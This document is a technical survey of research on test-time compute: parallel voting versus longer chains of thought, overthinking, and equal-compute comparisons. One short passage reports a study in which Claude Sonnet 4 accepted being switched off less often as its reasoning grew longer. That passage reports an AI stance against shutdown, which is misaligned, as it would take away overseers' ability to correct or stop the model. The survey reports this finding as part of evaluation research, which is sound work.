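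The depth of a single pass has grown slowly. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and OpenAI's chief scientist has put the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some designs can add serial computation without lengthening the chain. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) can repeat a block of layers as many times as the operator chooses before it writes a token, so the number of tokens no longer measures how much serial work went into an answer.

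### The two-path graph

Mirtaheri and colleagues used a graph problem to compare voting with longer chains. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. The model receives a list of edges, a start vertex s and two candidate endpoints, t₁ and t₂. Only one candidate can be reached from s by following edges, and the model has to name it. The vertices have random numbers and the edges come in random order, so no part of the list reveals the graph's overall shape. A chain can prove the correct answer by writing out a route from s to that endpoint.

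In the simplest version, the graph is two separate paths with k vertices each. The start is one end of one path, and the candidates are the far ends of both. Mirtaheri and colleagues model a chain of thought as a series of queries, each of which names a vertex and returns its neighbors. The number of queries represents the length of the chain. This model is a simplification. Earlier work suggests that a transformer with few layers can follow only a few links at once, but Mirtaheri and colleagues have no proof that real transformers are limited in exactly this way.

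An algorithm that starts at s and moves from neighbor to neighbor needs at most k − 1 queries to find the answer. With (k − 2)/2 queries or fewer, any algorithm is right with probability exactly 1/2. The proof is short, and paths of 20 vertices are enough to show how it works:

1. Number the positions along each path from 1 to 20. There are 19 gaps between neighboring positions.
2. A query reveals the edges on either side of one vertex, so it covers at most two gaps. Nine queries cover at most 18.
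3. At least one gap therefore remains, say between positions 7 and 8, where the algorithm has seen neither path's edge.
4. Imagine a second graph in which the paths swap partners at that gap, so that vertex 7 of each path joins vertex 8 of the other. All nine queries would have returned the same results.
5. The vertex numbers are random, so both graphs are equally likely. In one of them s leads to t₁ and in the other to t₂.

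After nine queries the algorithm can only guess, so it does no better than with none at all, whereas 19 queries guarantee the answer.

Suppose that 1,001 chains make nine queries each and then vote. If each vote is a fair coin flip, then p = 1/2 in Condorcet's theorem, and the majority is right half the time, just as a single chain would be. Together, the chains make about 9,000 queries on a graph with 40 vertices. Their pooled findings might well be enough to reconstruct the graph, but the vote uses only their final answers.

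### The bridge graph

The chains that fail on the two-path graph are too short to follow the route from end to end. Mirtaheri and colleagues designed a second graph, the bridge graph, on which a chain can be longer than the shortest route and still be almost useless. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one with ℓ edges and the other with 2ℓ. The endpoint comes after d of these stages, so the shortest route to it has ℓd edges. The full problem has two identical copies of the graph, with s at the start of one and a candidate at the end of each. The algorithm may query only s and vertices that earlier queries have returned.

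At a junction, the two routes look alike until the algorithm has followed one of them for ℓ steps. It has at most an even chance of picking the short one, and otherwise the stage takes at least 2ℓ queries. The average is therefore at least 1.5ℓ queries per stage, or 1.5ℓd for the whole route. A chain with a clearly smaller budget arrives only if it guesses right unusually often, and the probability of such luck shrinks exponentially with the number of stages. For any δ between 0 and 1, an algorithm that makes at most (1 − δ)·1.5ℓd queries is right with probability at most

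1/2 + exp(−¾δ²d).

On the other hand, (1 + δ)·2ℓd queries are enough for a success rate of at least 1 − exp(−½δ²d).

With 400 stages and δ = 0.2, the first budget is 1.2ℓd, which is 20% more than the shortest route, and the second is 2.4ℓd. A chain with the smaller budget has at most a six-in-a-million chance of reaching the endpoint, and it has to guess if it doesn't get there. Doubling the budget raises accuracy from almost exactly 50% to at least 99.96%.

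A reliable vote over the shorter chains would take more than 100 billion of them, because the correct answer leads the wrong one by about six votes in a million and the number of chains required is roughly 4 divided by the square of that lead. With a verifier that recognized a complete route, only one chain would have to complete one, so about half a million chains would be enough. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of stages in the graph.

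### Why a vote adds almost no depth

Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a theorem about transformers directly, without using the query model. It covers the extreme case where the voting chains have a fixed length, however large the graph.

A transformer can solve every problem of this kind with a single chain if the chain's length may grow as a fixed power of the number of vertices n, because with enough tokens it can imitate an ordinary search program step by step. If a majority vote is taken over chains of any fixed length instead, and the number of chains grows as any fixed power of n, then for infinitely many graph sizes there is some graph on which the majority is right with probability below 1/2 + 1/n.

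The argument treats a forward pass as a fixed-depth circuit of simple logic gates and gates that output the majority of their inputs. A chain of 50 tokens stacks 50 of these circuits, so its depth is still fixed. Running many chains in parallel makes the circuit wider but no deeper, and counting the votes adds only one majority gate, so the whole voting procedure also has fixed depth. If voting gave the correct answer on every large graph with even a slim advantage over chance, some fixed-depth circuit of manageable size could decide whether two vertices of a graph are connected.

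The theorem assumes that no such circuit exists, which complexity theorists write as L ⊄ TC⁰. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of this kind can solve, and L is the class that a computer can solve with very little working memory, roughly enough to keep track of a few positions in its input. Connectivity is among the hardest problems in L, so circuits that could solve it could solve everything in L. In 2025 the assumption was a common but unproven conjecture. If it is false, the negative half of the theorem no longer follows.

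### Experiments on graphs

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested whether actual models behave like this by training small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs of up to five stages, with a dead end added at each junction. Some models learned from chains that listed the shortest route. Others learned from full records of a depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck and then goes back to try another. A third group learned from only the route that such a search eventually finds, without the failed attempts. On five-stage graphs, the models trained on full searches found a valid route every time, those trained without the failed attempts found one 11% of the time, and those trained on shortest routes found one 0% of the time.

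The models trained on shortest routes chose turns no better than chance. Their success rate was 1/(3·4ᵈ⁻¹) for d stages, which is one in 48 for three stages and one in 768 for five. When the researchers sampled many chains and used a checker to pick out a valid route, accuracy rose as it would for independent random guesses, so the number of chains needed grew exponentially with the number of stages. Majority voting did worse than the checker. For the search-trained model, one longer chain beat several shorter ones at every total token budget tested, even though the checker was used to pick out a valid route from the shorter ones.

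Training can also make the chains longer. Mirtaheri and colleagues further trained the model that had learned from edited searches, this time on its own successful attempts, some of which contained detours absent from the original data. After four rounds, its success rate on three-stage graphs had risen from 21% to 92%, and its chains had grown longer, as DeepSeek-R1's did during reinforcement learning.

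They then gave a two-stage bridge graph to three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, including a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each of 32 random labelings, they generated up to 64 chains of 4,096 tokens, cut each chain off at regular intervals, and forced an answer at each cutoff. Accuracy stayed close to chance for roughly the first thousand tokens, many of which described the model's approach. Voting helped only at lengths where single chains did better than chance.

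Beyond that point, voting can work better. A chain long enough to finish most searches gains little from further tokens, but a few extra votes still help a lot when single chains are usually right. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude from their experiments that once chains are long enough, parallel samples use extra compute more efficiently than longer chains do. They do not say how long that is, and voting never became more efficient for the small search-trained model. They expect the best mix to vary by problem. Their experiments also provide little evidence about overthinking, in which extra length lowers accuracy.

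### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) compares voting with reasoning on a more routine task. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it measures only how long the model can keep carrying out simple steps.

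Small error rates matter a great deal here. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, it gets through t steps without error with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is therefore

t = ln s / ln p.

If its error rate stays constant, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. For one that is right 99.9% of the time, the figure is 693 steps. Real models did worse than this. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought and with one word per turn, was almost perfect at the first step, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes, so part of the decline came from seeing their own errors. Earlier errors did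 not have this effect on versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before each answer.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether voting could replace reasoning in Gemma 3 12B. They measured how many tokens the model used per turn with a chain of thought, then had it answer without one as many times as fitted into that number of tokens and took the majority answer at each turn. Voting improved accuracy only marginally. The model with voting was less reliable than a larger model answering once without reasoning, and much less reliable than Gemma 3 12B with a chain of thought.

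The study also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, and GPT-5 handled 2,176.

However, adding up a list is less serial than it looks. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in theory learn to do it in a single pass, so the number of layers does not explain why large models failed at seven words. They therefore repeated the single-turn test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which complexity theorists generally believe no fixed-depth circuit can compute for sequences of every length. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, though the models could multiply far more with it. But multiplying two matrices takes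 only eight multiplications and four additions, so this failure too must reflect what the models had learned rather than a limit on depth. They compared voting with written steps in only one model and only on the running total. The result is evidence that voting is a poor substitute for written steps in practice, but it does not test the theorem about fixed-length chains.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

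In their Serial Scaling Hypothesis, Liu and colleagues claim much more broadly that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning, decision making and modeling physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

They call a problem parallel if circuits of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. They call all other problems inherently serial. For an input of a million tokens, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so a parallel problem might take 20 or 400 (20 squared) consecutive steps instead of a million. They assume that some problems that ordinary programs solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, which they describe as a widely held but unproven belief.

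One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each either on or off. Eight simple rules determine a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. By choosing the starting row, a programmer can make the cells carry out any computation, so a general shortcut to the thousandth row would also be a shortcut for every other program. Their other examples include the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions, but not moral ones. They argue that a math word problem is a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and that evaluating such networks is in general as hard to parallelize as anything ordinary programs can do in reasonable time. They also cite benchmarks on which longer chains beat majority voting at the same token budget.

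The graph problem that Mirtaheri and colleagues studied can be solved quickly by many processors working in parallel. Each vertex gets its own processor, which first computes which vertices are two steps away. It then uses the results from the processors at those vertices to compute which are four steps away, then eight, so ten rounds cover a path of a thousand vertices. This works because the processors exchange results after every round. Chains that vote exchange nothing until they have finished, so voting can fail even on problems that other parallel methods solve quickly.

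Liu and colleagues list several limits to the hypothesis. It concerns worst cases, so a parallel method may solve most of the examples people meet even if the problem is inherently serial in general. A school word problem, for instance, has only a handful of steps, though such problems could in principle be much longer. For problems that ordinary programs cannot solve in reasonable time, the main obstacle may be the amount of computation rather than its order. Liu and colleagues also say that researchers still need to measure how serial practical tasks are.

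A parallel method may also find an approximate answer that is good enough. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program can estimate the value of an action by looking a limited number of steps ahead. This limits the serial work, and the estimates are still useful in practice.

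## Where a longer chain stops helping

On the bridge graphs, short chains failed because they ended before the search was complete. Overthinking is the opposite problem, in which accuracy falls because a chain runs too long. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that many studies find the same inverted U, in which accuracy rises with length, peaks and then declines. But the decline means different things depending on how researchers obtained their long chains. Some prevented the model from finishing, some asked it to reason more, and some sorted chains by the length they happened to reach.

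### Forcing a model to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, took Muennighoff and colleagues' budget forcing much further, inserting "Wait" again and again. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means that they learned to reason by imitating its outputs. On GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, accuracy first rose and then fell for every model. The smallest model had these results:

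| Questions | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 385 (no forcing) | 82.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,100 | 87.3% |
| GSM8K | 15,980 | 70.3% |
| MATH-500 | 2,657 (no forcing) | 83.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,983 | 84.7% |
| MATH-500 | 16,109 | 78.3% |

The score at each length includes every question, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the fall. The model did give worse answers to the same questions, but this was after the software had stretched its GSM8K chains to about 40 times their normal length, which no ordinary user would do.

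### A wider spread of answers

Ghosal and colleagues propose that each "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied, and that this variety alone could produce the inverted U. In their mathematical model, possible answers lie on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The reward for an answer follows another bell curve, with standard deviation r, and the two centers are a distance D apart. The expected reward is

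R = 1/√(2π(σ² + r²)) · exp(−D²/(2(σ² + r²))).

As σ grows, the exponential factor rises because more answers land near the correct one, but the factor in front of it falls because answers also spread far from the correct one. Setting the derivative to zero shows that R peaks when σ² + r² = D². With D = 3 and r = 1, R is 0.030 at σ = 1, peaks at 0.081 near σ = 2.8, and drops to 0.038 at σ = 10. If the model's answers already center on the correct one, extra spread only lowers the reward.

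To test the idea, they measured entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers vary. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 without forcing to 0.12 near the accuracy peak, and to 3.0 at 16,109 tokens. They conclude that the early gains from forcing are largely an illusion.

That conclusion goes too far. If a model's answer is correct more often, the gain is real, whatever produced it. Entropy would also rise if the model were replacing correct answers with different wrong ones each time, so the measurement doesn't establish the proposed explanation. The average entropy of 3.0 is also odd, because with 78.3% of answers correct, the model would have to spread its errors over more than a thousand different answers per question. The measure probably counts different wordings of the same answer as separate answers. The bell-shaped reward also assumes that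 close answers earn credit, but on most mathematics questions they don't.

### Abandoning a correct answer

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems to see when answers changed. They tested s1-32B, the model from Muennighoff and colleagues, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, using budget forcing to hold each chain to a set length between 500 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000.

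The decline came much earlier on easy questions. MATH-500 problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Answers began to change from correct to incorrect more often than the reverse at about 2,000 tokens on the two easiest levels and at about 8,000 on level 5. Accuracy peaked at roughly 1,000 tokens on level 1 and 7,500 on level 5.

In one AIME counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000, it had rechecked the boundary cases and changed the answer to 198 to correct a supposed overcount. Zhou, Ling and colleagues read 80 cases in which a correct answer became incorrect. In 67.5% of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. In another 20%, it tried a different method and made a mistake carrying it out. In the remaining 12.5%, the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

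However, their counts of these changes do not fit their accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens onward, they report that correct answers were lost 79 times and gained 24 times on the AIME, a net loss of 55 among 60 problems. Accuracy over the same range fell by only 0.9 points, or about half a problem, so the counts deserve little weight. There is some independent support for the broader pattern that accuracy peaks earlier on easy questions. Ghosal and colleagues' smallest model peaked near 1,100 tokens on GSM8K and near 5,000 on the harder MATH-500.

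Small errors at each step could also produce a peak. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites earlier work that explains the inverted U this way, and itself proposes limits on the model's attention as the source of the errors. A simple example shows how a peak can arise. Suppose a model divides a calculation into n steps, and each step goes wrong with probability 0.001 + 10/n². The second term shrinks as the steps get smaller and easier, while the first is the risk of a slip on any step, however easy. If the model never corrects a mistake, it succeeds with probability

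(1 − 0.001 − 10/n²)ⁿ,

which is 34% for 10 steps, 82% for 100 and 36% for 1,000. A stronger model can take bigger steps safely, so its best chain is shorter, as the earlier work also found. A model that catches its own mistakes would not follow this formula.

A long chain may also contain little sustained reasoning. The same paper cites a study of "underthinking", in which models dropped promising approaches too soon. Incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. If a 10,000-token chain starts over five times without keeping anything from earlier attempts, its final answer uses far fewer than 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

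### Irrelevant details

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy even when the model is free to end its reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses very easy questions with distracting material in the middle. A typical prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two.

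The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In one set-up, they either prompted the model for a certain amount of reasoning, with phrases such as "think harder" and a token limit, or chose one of its built-in effort levels. In the other, the prompt did not mention length. They sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

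Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning got longer, whether or not it chose its own reasoning length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, but only when it chose its own length. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In their reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

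DeepSeek-R1's sharp decline in accuracy did not appear when the researchers assigned the length of its reasoning, which suggests that distraction made some of its chains long, rather than the reverse. Assigning Opus 4 a larger budget did lower its accuracy, so the extra reasoning itself was harmful in that model.

A familiar framing can mislead a model in a similar way. One prompt describes a room with a 50.7% chance that at least two people in it share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Models recognized the birthday paradox and started the well-known calculation. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on these questions, probably because the paradox became harder to recognize.

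In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this.

On logic puzzles with many constraints, longer responses were less accurate when models chose their own length. Assigning larger budgets gave mixed results, and Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its budget grew. In the longest responses, models often tested one hypothesis after another and questioned sound deductions.

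Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, so they had to design tasks that would produce it. These tasks show that a decline is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. The models they tested date from 2025. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning can also hurt on factual questions, as Kojima and colleagues' result on everyday knowledge had suggested.

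Longer reasoning can also change answers to questions with no answer key. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget grew, the share of its responses that accepted this fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it hardly changed. Trends on most of their other safety questions were weak or noisy. Several later studies look at how length affects verdicts on moral cases.

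### Harder questions draw longer chains

Much of the other evidence for overthinking comes from comparing chains that naturally differ in length. *Know When to Stop* (2026), for example, sorted 960 responses to AIME problems by length and found that accuracy fell steadily from the shortest to the longest. The paper takes this as confirmation that the extra computation was largely unproductive.

Harder problems tend to produce both longer chains and more wrong answers. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, varied the size of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. As the problems got larger, the models' output length grew as a power of problem size, while the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially. Long chains would therefore be less accurate on average even if every extra token helped, so their lower accuracy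 doesn't show that the extra length causes errors.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues do not control for problem difficulty in the test they use to show that forcing did not cause their results. Without forcing, the DeepSeek model was right 71.9% of the time in chains under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% of the time in chains over 12,000. But the longer chains came mostly from harder problems, which could explain some of the drop.

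Comparing several responses to the same question controls for differences between questions. Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, sampled five solutions to each of 400 AIME problems from DeepSeek-R1. The shortest solution was correct 89.0% of the time, a random one 85.0%, and the longest 78.2%. But length may be a symptom rather than a cause of error, because a model that gets stuck keeps writing and is also more likely to be wrong. When two solutions to the same problem were both correct, the longer one had more words such as "maybe" and "wait" per hundred words in 67% of cases. Training may strengthen the habit of writing more when stuck, because many common algorithms divide an attempt's reward by its length, so writing more dilutes the penalty for a wrong answer.

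Researchers have to follow the same chains over time to find out whether further reasoning damages answers. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) did this with six small reasoning models in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain, had the model answer immediately from the copy, and let the original continue.

Suppose four chains are running and three of them currently have the correct answer. Two of those three finish. The remaining pair has one correct answer, so accuracy among running chains drops from 75% to 50% although no answer has changed. To separate this effect from real changes, let A(T) be 1 if a chain's answer after T tokens is correct and 0 if not, and let M(T) be the average of A(T) over chains still running at T. If E′ is the average over chains still running at a later point T′, then

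M(T′) − M(T) = E′[A(T′) − A(T)] + (E′[A(T)] − M(T)).

The first term is the change in the answers of the chains that continue. The rest is the effect of other chains finishing. On MATH-500 the two pulled in opposite directions:

| Model | Range in tokens | Accuracy of running chains | Change in their answers | Effect of chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2,048–4,096 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
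| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,048–4,096 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048–4,096 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,096–16,384 | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

The figures are in percentage points. In the last row, the improvement in answers is uncertain enough that they may have become slightly worse, but the overall fall is still due to fewer chains finishing.

Models sometimes reach a correct answer, keep reasoning and end with a wrong one. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 points in the reasoning at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the correct answer and ran four new continuations from each. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. At 348 of the points, all four kept the correct answer, so the losses came from a small number of problems. Even a rule that stopped every chain at its best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points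 for this model and 2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

They also inserted a false correction at 90 of these points, telling the model it had made an error and giving it a wrong answer. When the model had to answer at once, it was correct only 32.2% of the time. When it could keep reasoning, it usually recovered and was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction.

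These results are consistent with those of Ghosal and colleagues, who forced models to continue past the point where they would have stopped. Zhou, Rong and Lin let each chain run until the model finished or reached the token limit. Together, the two studies suggest that, on mathematics questions, further reasoning seldom worsens a small reasoning model's answer before the model would stop on its own, but can do so when the model is forced to continue after that point.

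### Improvement beyond the training budget

A model may handle long chains badly because it rarely or never produced them in training. Raschka explains that the effort settings in current products differ from a string of forced "Waits" because models learn during training to reason at those levels. Tillman asks what happens when a model uses more computation on a task than it ever did in training. If two models produced chains of at most 100,000 tokens in training, one might improve up to that length and then level off, while the other might still be improving at a million. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

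A single unusually long training task would distort this comparison, so Tillman starts from a level N chosen so that only about 1% of training compute goes to tasks that use more than N each. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares performance beyond N with the trend below it. If f is the curve that fits performance up to N, then performance at a larger amount C is

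f(N) + p·[f(C) − f(N)].

If the earlier trend predicts a rise from 60% to 80% and the model reaches 70%, p is 0.5.

According to Tillman, there is good evidence that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not improve past the reasoning budgets used in their training. Labs began to produce models that do only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. Tillman expects the ceiling to be higher in fields like mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognize partial progress, than on a question like embryo selection, where it has much less partial progress to recognize.

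*E3*, a paper on extrapolation, found that most existing reasoning models did not improve much when allowed to reason past their training budgets. Its recipe, *e3*, trains models to test several hypotheses within a chain before settling on an answer. The recipe relies on checking a solution often being easier than producing one, and it uses incorrect attempts in training to encourage longer searches.

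Evidence about the newest models is less direct, because labs do not publish how much compute their models use per task in training. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual compute limits in tests of AI agents changes both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Standard limits can therefore understate what agents can do, but the report doesn't show whether the larger budgets exceeded those in training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period it covers.

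Tillman's distinction limits what we can infer about current models from the forced-continuation studies. Ghosal and colleagues tested only models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Zhou, Ling and colleagues tested two models of the same generation. A peak at 12,000 tokens in such a model is poor evidence that a late-2026 model will peak there, or that it will peak at all on a hard problem.

But training budgets cannot explain every decline. Ghosal and colleagues' smallest model began to lose accuracy on GSM8K past 1,100 tokens. That is well within its normal range, since in Zhou, Rong and Lin's tests the same model was still reasoning at 16,384 tokens in 11% of its MATH-500 chains. Compute extrapolation might not prevent this kind of decline, which comes from prolonging work on an easy question. Compute extrapolation also doesn't address the distractor results, since Claude Opus 4 became less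 accurate at reasoning budgets it could use without forcing. Only repeating those tests on newer models would show whether they have the same weakness.

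## Comparisons at equal compute, and methods that combine the two

Experiments that give voting and serial reasoning the same budget have produced conflicting results. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found serial reasoning ahead in 43 of 45 comparisons. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, also found it ahead at every budget they tried. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found voting ahead in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, as did Gu, De and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. Mirzaei found nothing that reliably beat repeated sampling.

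The five studies disagree mostly because they used different procedures for serial reasoning, held different quantities equal when comparing methods, and tested models of very different ability.

| Study | Models | Questions | Serial method | Held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Chopra | Five open models | AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA Diamond | Prompts to continue and check the reasoning | Maximum tokens | Serial ahead in 43 of 45 comparisons |
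| Zeng and colleagues | QwQ, R1-Distill-32B | AIME 2022–2024 | Up to 40 forced continuations | Tokens generated | Parallel has higher coverage |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, Gemini 2.5 Flash | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | Up to eight full attempts, each written with earlier ones in view | Number of solutions | Parallel ahead |
| Mirzaei | Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | GSM8K, MATH-500 | Rounds of self-criticism and rewriting | Tokens generated | Parallel ahead in all 12 comparisons with forced revision, reliably in seven |
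| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | A 36-billion-parameter model trained to check and revise | 456 competition programming problems | Up to 16 rounds of checking and rewriting | Tokens generated | Serial ahead at every budget |

The gaps also differ greatly in size. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with Sharma and Chopra's six-step serial method and 30.0% with a vote over six chains. Mirzaei's largest model scored 66.7% on MATH-500 when it criticized and rewrote its answers, and 73.0% with a vote that used the same number of tokens. At about 160,000 tokens per problem, Zhang, Guo and colleagues measured roughly 49% for serial and 45% for parallel.

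### What the model did in the serial runs

The theory that favors long chains concerns a single chain that runs until the calculation is complete, and none of the five head-to-head tests examined exactly that. Sharma and Chopra came closest. They let the model write up to 4,096 tokens, told it to continue and look for errors, and repeated this for three, six or nine steps. They chose the final answer by a vote over the answers at each step, so even their serial method included some voting.

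Zeng and colleagues extended models' finished reasoning by deleting the final answer and inserting "Wait" or "Alternatively". They did this 40 times for each of 90 AIME problems. R1-Distill-32B improved over the first few revisions and then levelled off, while QwQ, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, got steadily worse. Revision turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 10% of the time, and when R1-Distill-32B started with a wrong answer, it kept that answer in 72% of cases.

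The parallel runs used ten samples per problem. At the same number of tokens, they had clearly higher coverage than the serial runs, even though a serial run counted as covering a problem if any of its revisions was correct. Voting also raised R1-Distill-32B's score from 59.8% with two samples, which are too few for a vote to help, to 72.9% with 16.

In Gu and colleagues' serial runs, the model wrote up to eight complete solutions. Before each new one, the software showed it either the previous solution or all earlier ones, followed by a request such as "Please re-answer." *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes serial scaling along one trajectory, where at most one text is unfinished at any time, from scaling that builds up a bank of completed candidates. Successive full solutions fit both descriptions. Each new solution depends on earlier ones, as steps in a chain do,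 but the model starts its reasoning afresh each time and usually sees only the finished solutions, not the reasoning behind them. If this method fails, that is therefore only weak evidence against a single chain in which all intermediate results remain available to the model.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about longer single chains. They compared their model before and after reinforcement learning, which lengthened its chains from roughly 20,000 to over 60,000 tokens. Its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, rose from 57–59% to 73%. Coverage was also higher after training at every total token budget, so fewer, longer chains beat more numerous, shorter ones even if a correct answer was always selected when there was one. But the training also improved the model in other ways, so the gain can't all be attributed to longer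 chains.

### What each study held equal

The 4,096-token limit probably explains much of Sharma and Chopra's result. With six chains, both methods could use up to 24,576 tokens in total, but each parallel chain had to finish within 4,096, while the serial chain could continue across all six steps. Zeng and colleagues found that limits below 16,000 tokens substantially reduced reasoning models' accuracy on the AIME. They tested different models, but if Sharma and Chopra's chains also needed more than 4,096 tokens, many of the votes came from unfinished chains.

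The results support this explanation. Averaged over all models and numbers of chains, the advantage of serial reasoning was 18.5 points on the two AIME exams but only 4.5 points on GPQA Diamond, where solutions are typically shorter. For Qwen3-235B on the 2024 AIME, voting accuracy was 43.3% with three chains and 40.0% with nine. Adding votes also could not help on the two-path graph when every chain was too short. Sharma and Chopra therefore give good evidence that chains should be long enough to finish, but not that continuing a finished chain beats sampling another one.

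Some of the reported figures also conflict. For GPT-OSS-120B with six steps on the 2024 AIME, the main results list 66.7% for the serial method, but a comparison of seven ways to combine the same steps lists at most 56.7%, the same as the parallel score. Errors of this size could erase a few of the serial method's 43 wins, but they could not explain the large gaps for the Qwen3 models.

Gu and colleagues' comparison favors parallel sampling for a different reason. They gave both methods the same number of solutions, but the model reasoned less when it could see earlier ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its earlier solutions, it eventually spent fewer than 2,000 reasoning tokens per programming problem. Eight parallel solutions therefore used considerably more reasoning than eight serial ones. Matching the tokens would have allowed more serial attempts, but these probably wouldn't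 have closed the gap, because the model's accuracy stayed flat as attempts were added when it could see its full history.

Mirzaei matches compute the most carefully, comparing each method with a vote that uses exactly the same average number of tokens, by interpolating between whole numbers of samples. The count excludes tokens that the model reads. Including them would make the serial methods look even worse, because self-criticism sends earlier answers back to the model, while a vote sends the same short question each time.

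Tokens also differ in price from one model to another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, charged every call in dollars, including those in which a model criticized or chose among answers. They compared one cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 60 competition mathematics problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per problem |
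|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 76.7% | $0.051 |
| The same, with one round of criticism and revision | 80.0% | $0.096 |
| The same, choosing among three answers | 86.7% | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | $0.103 |

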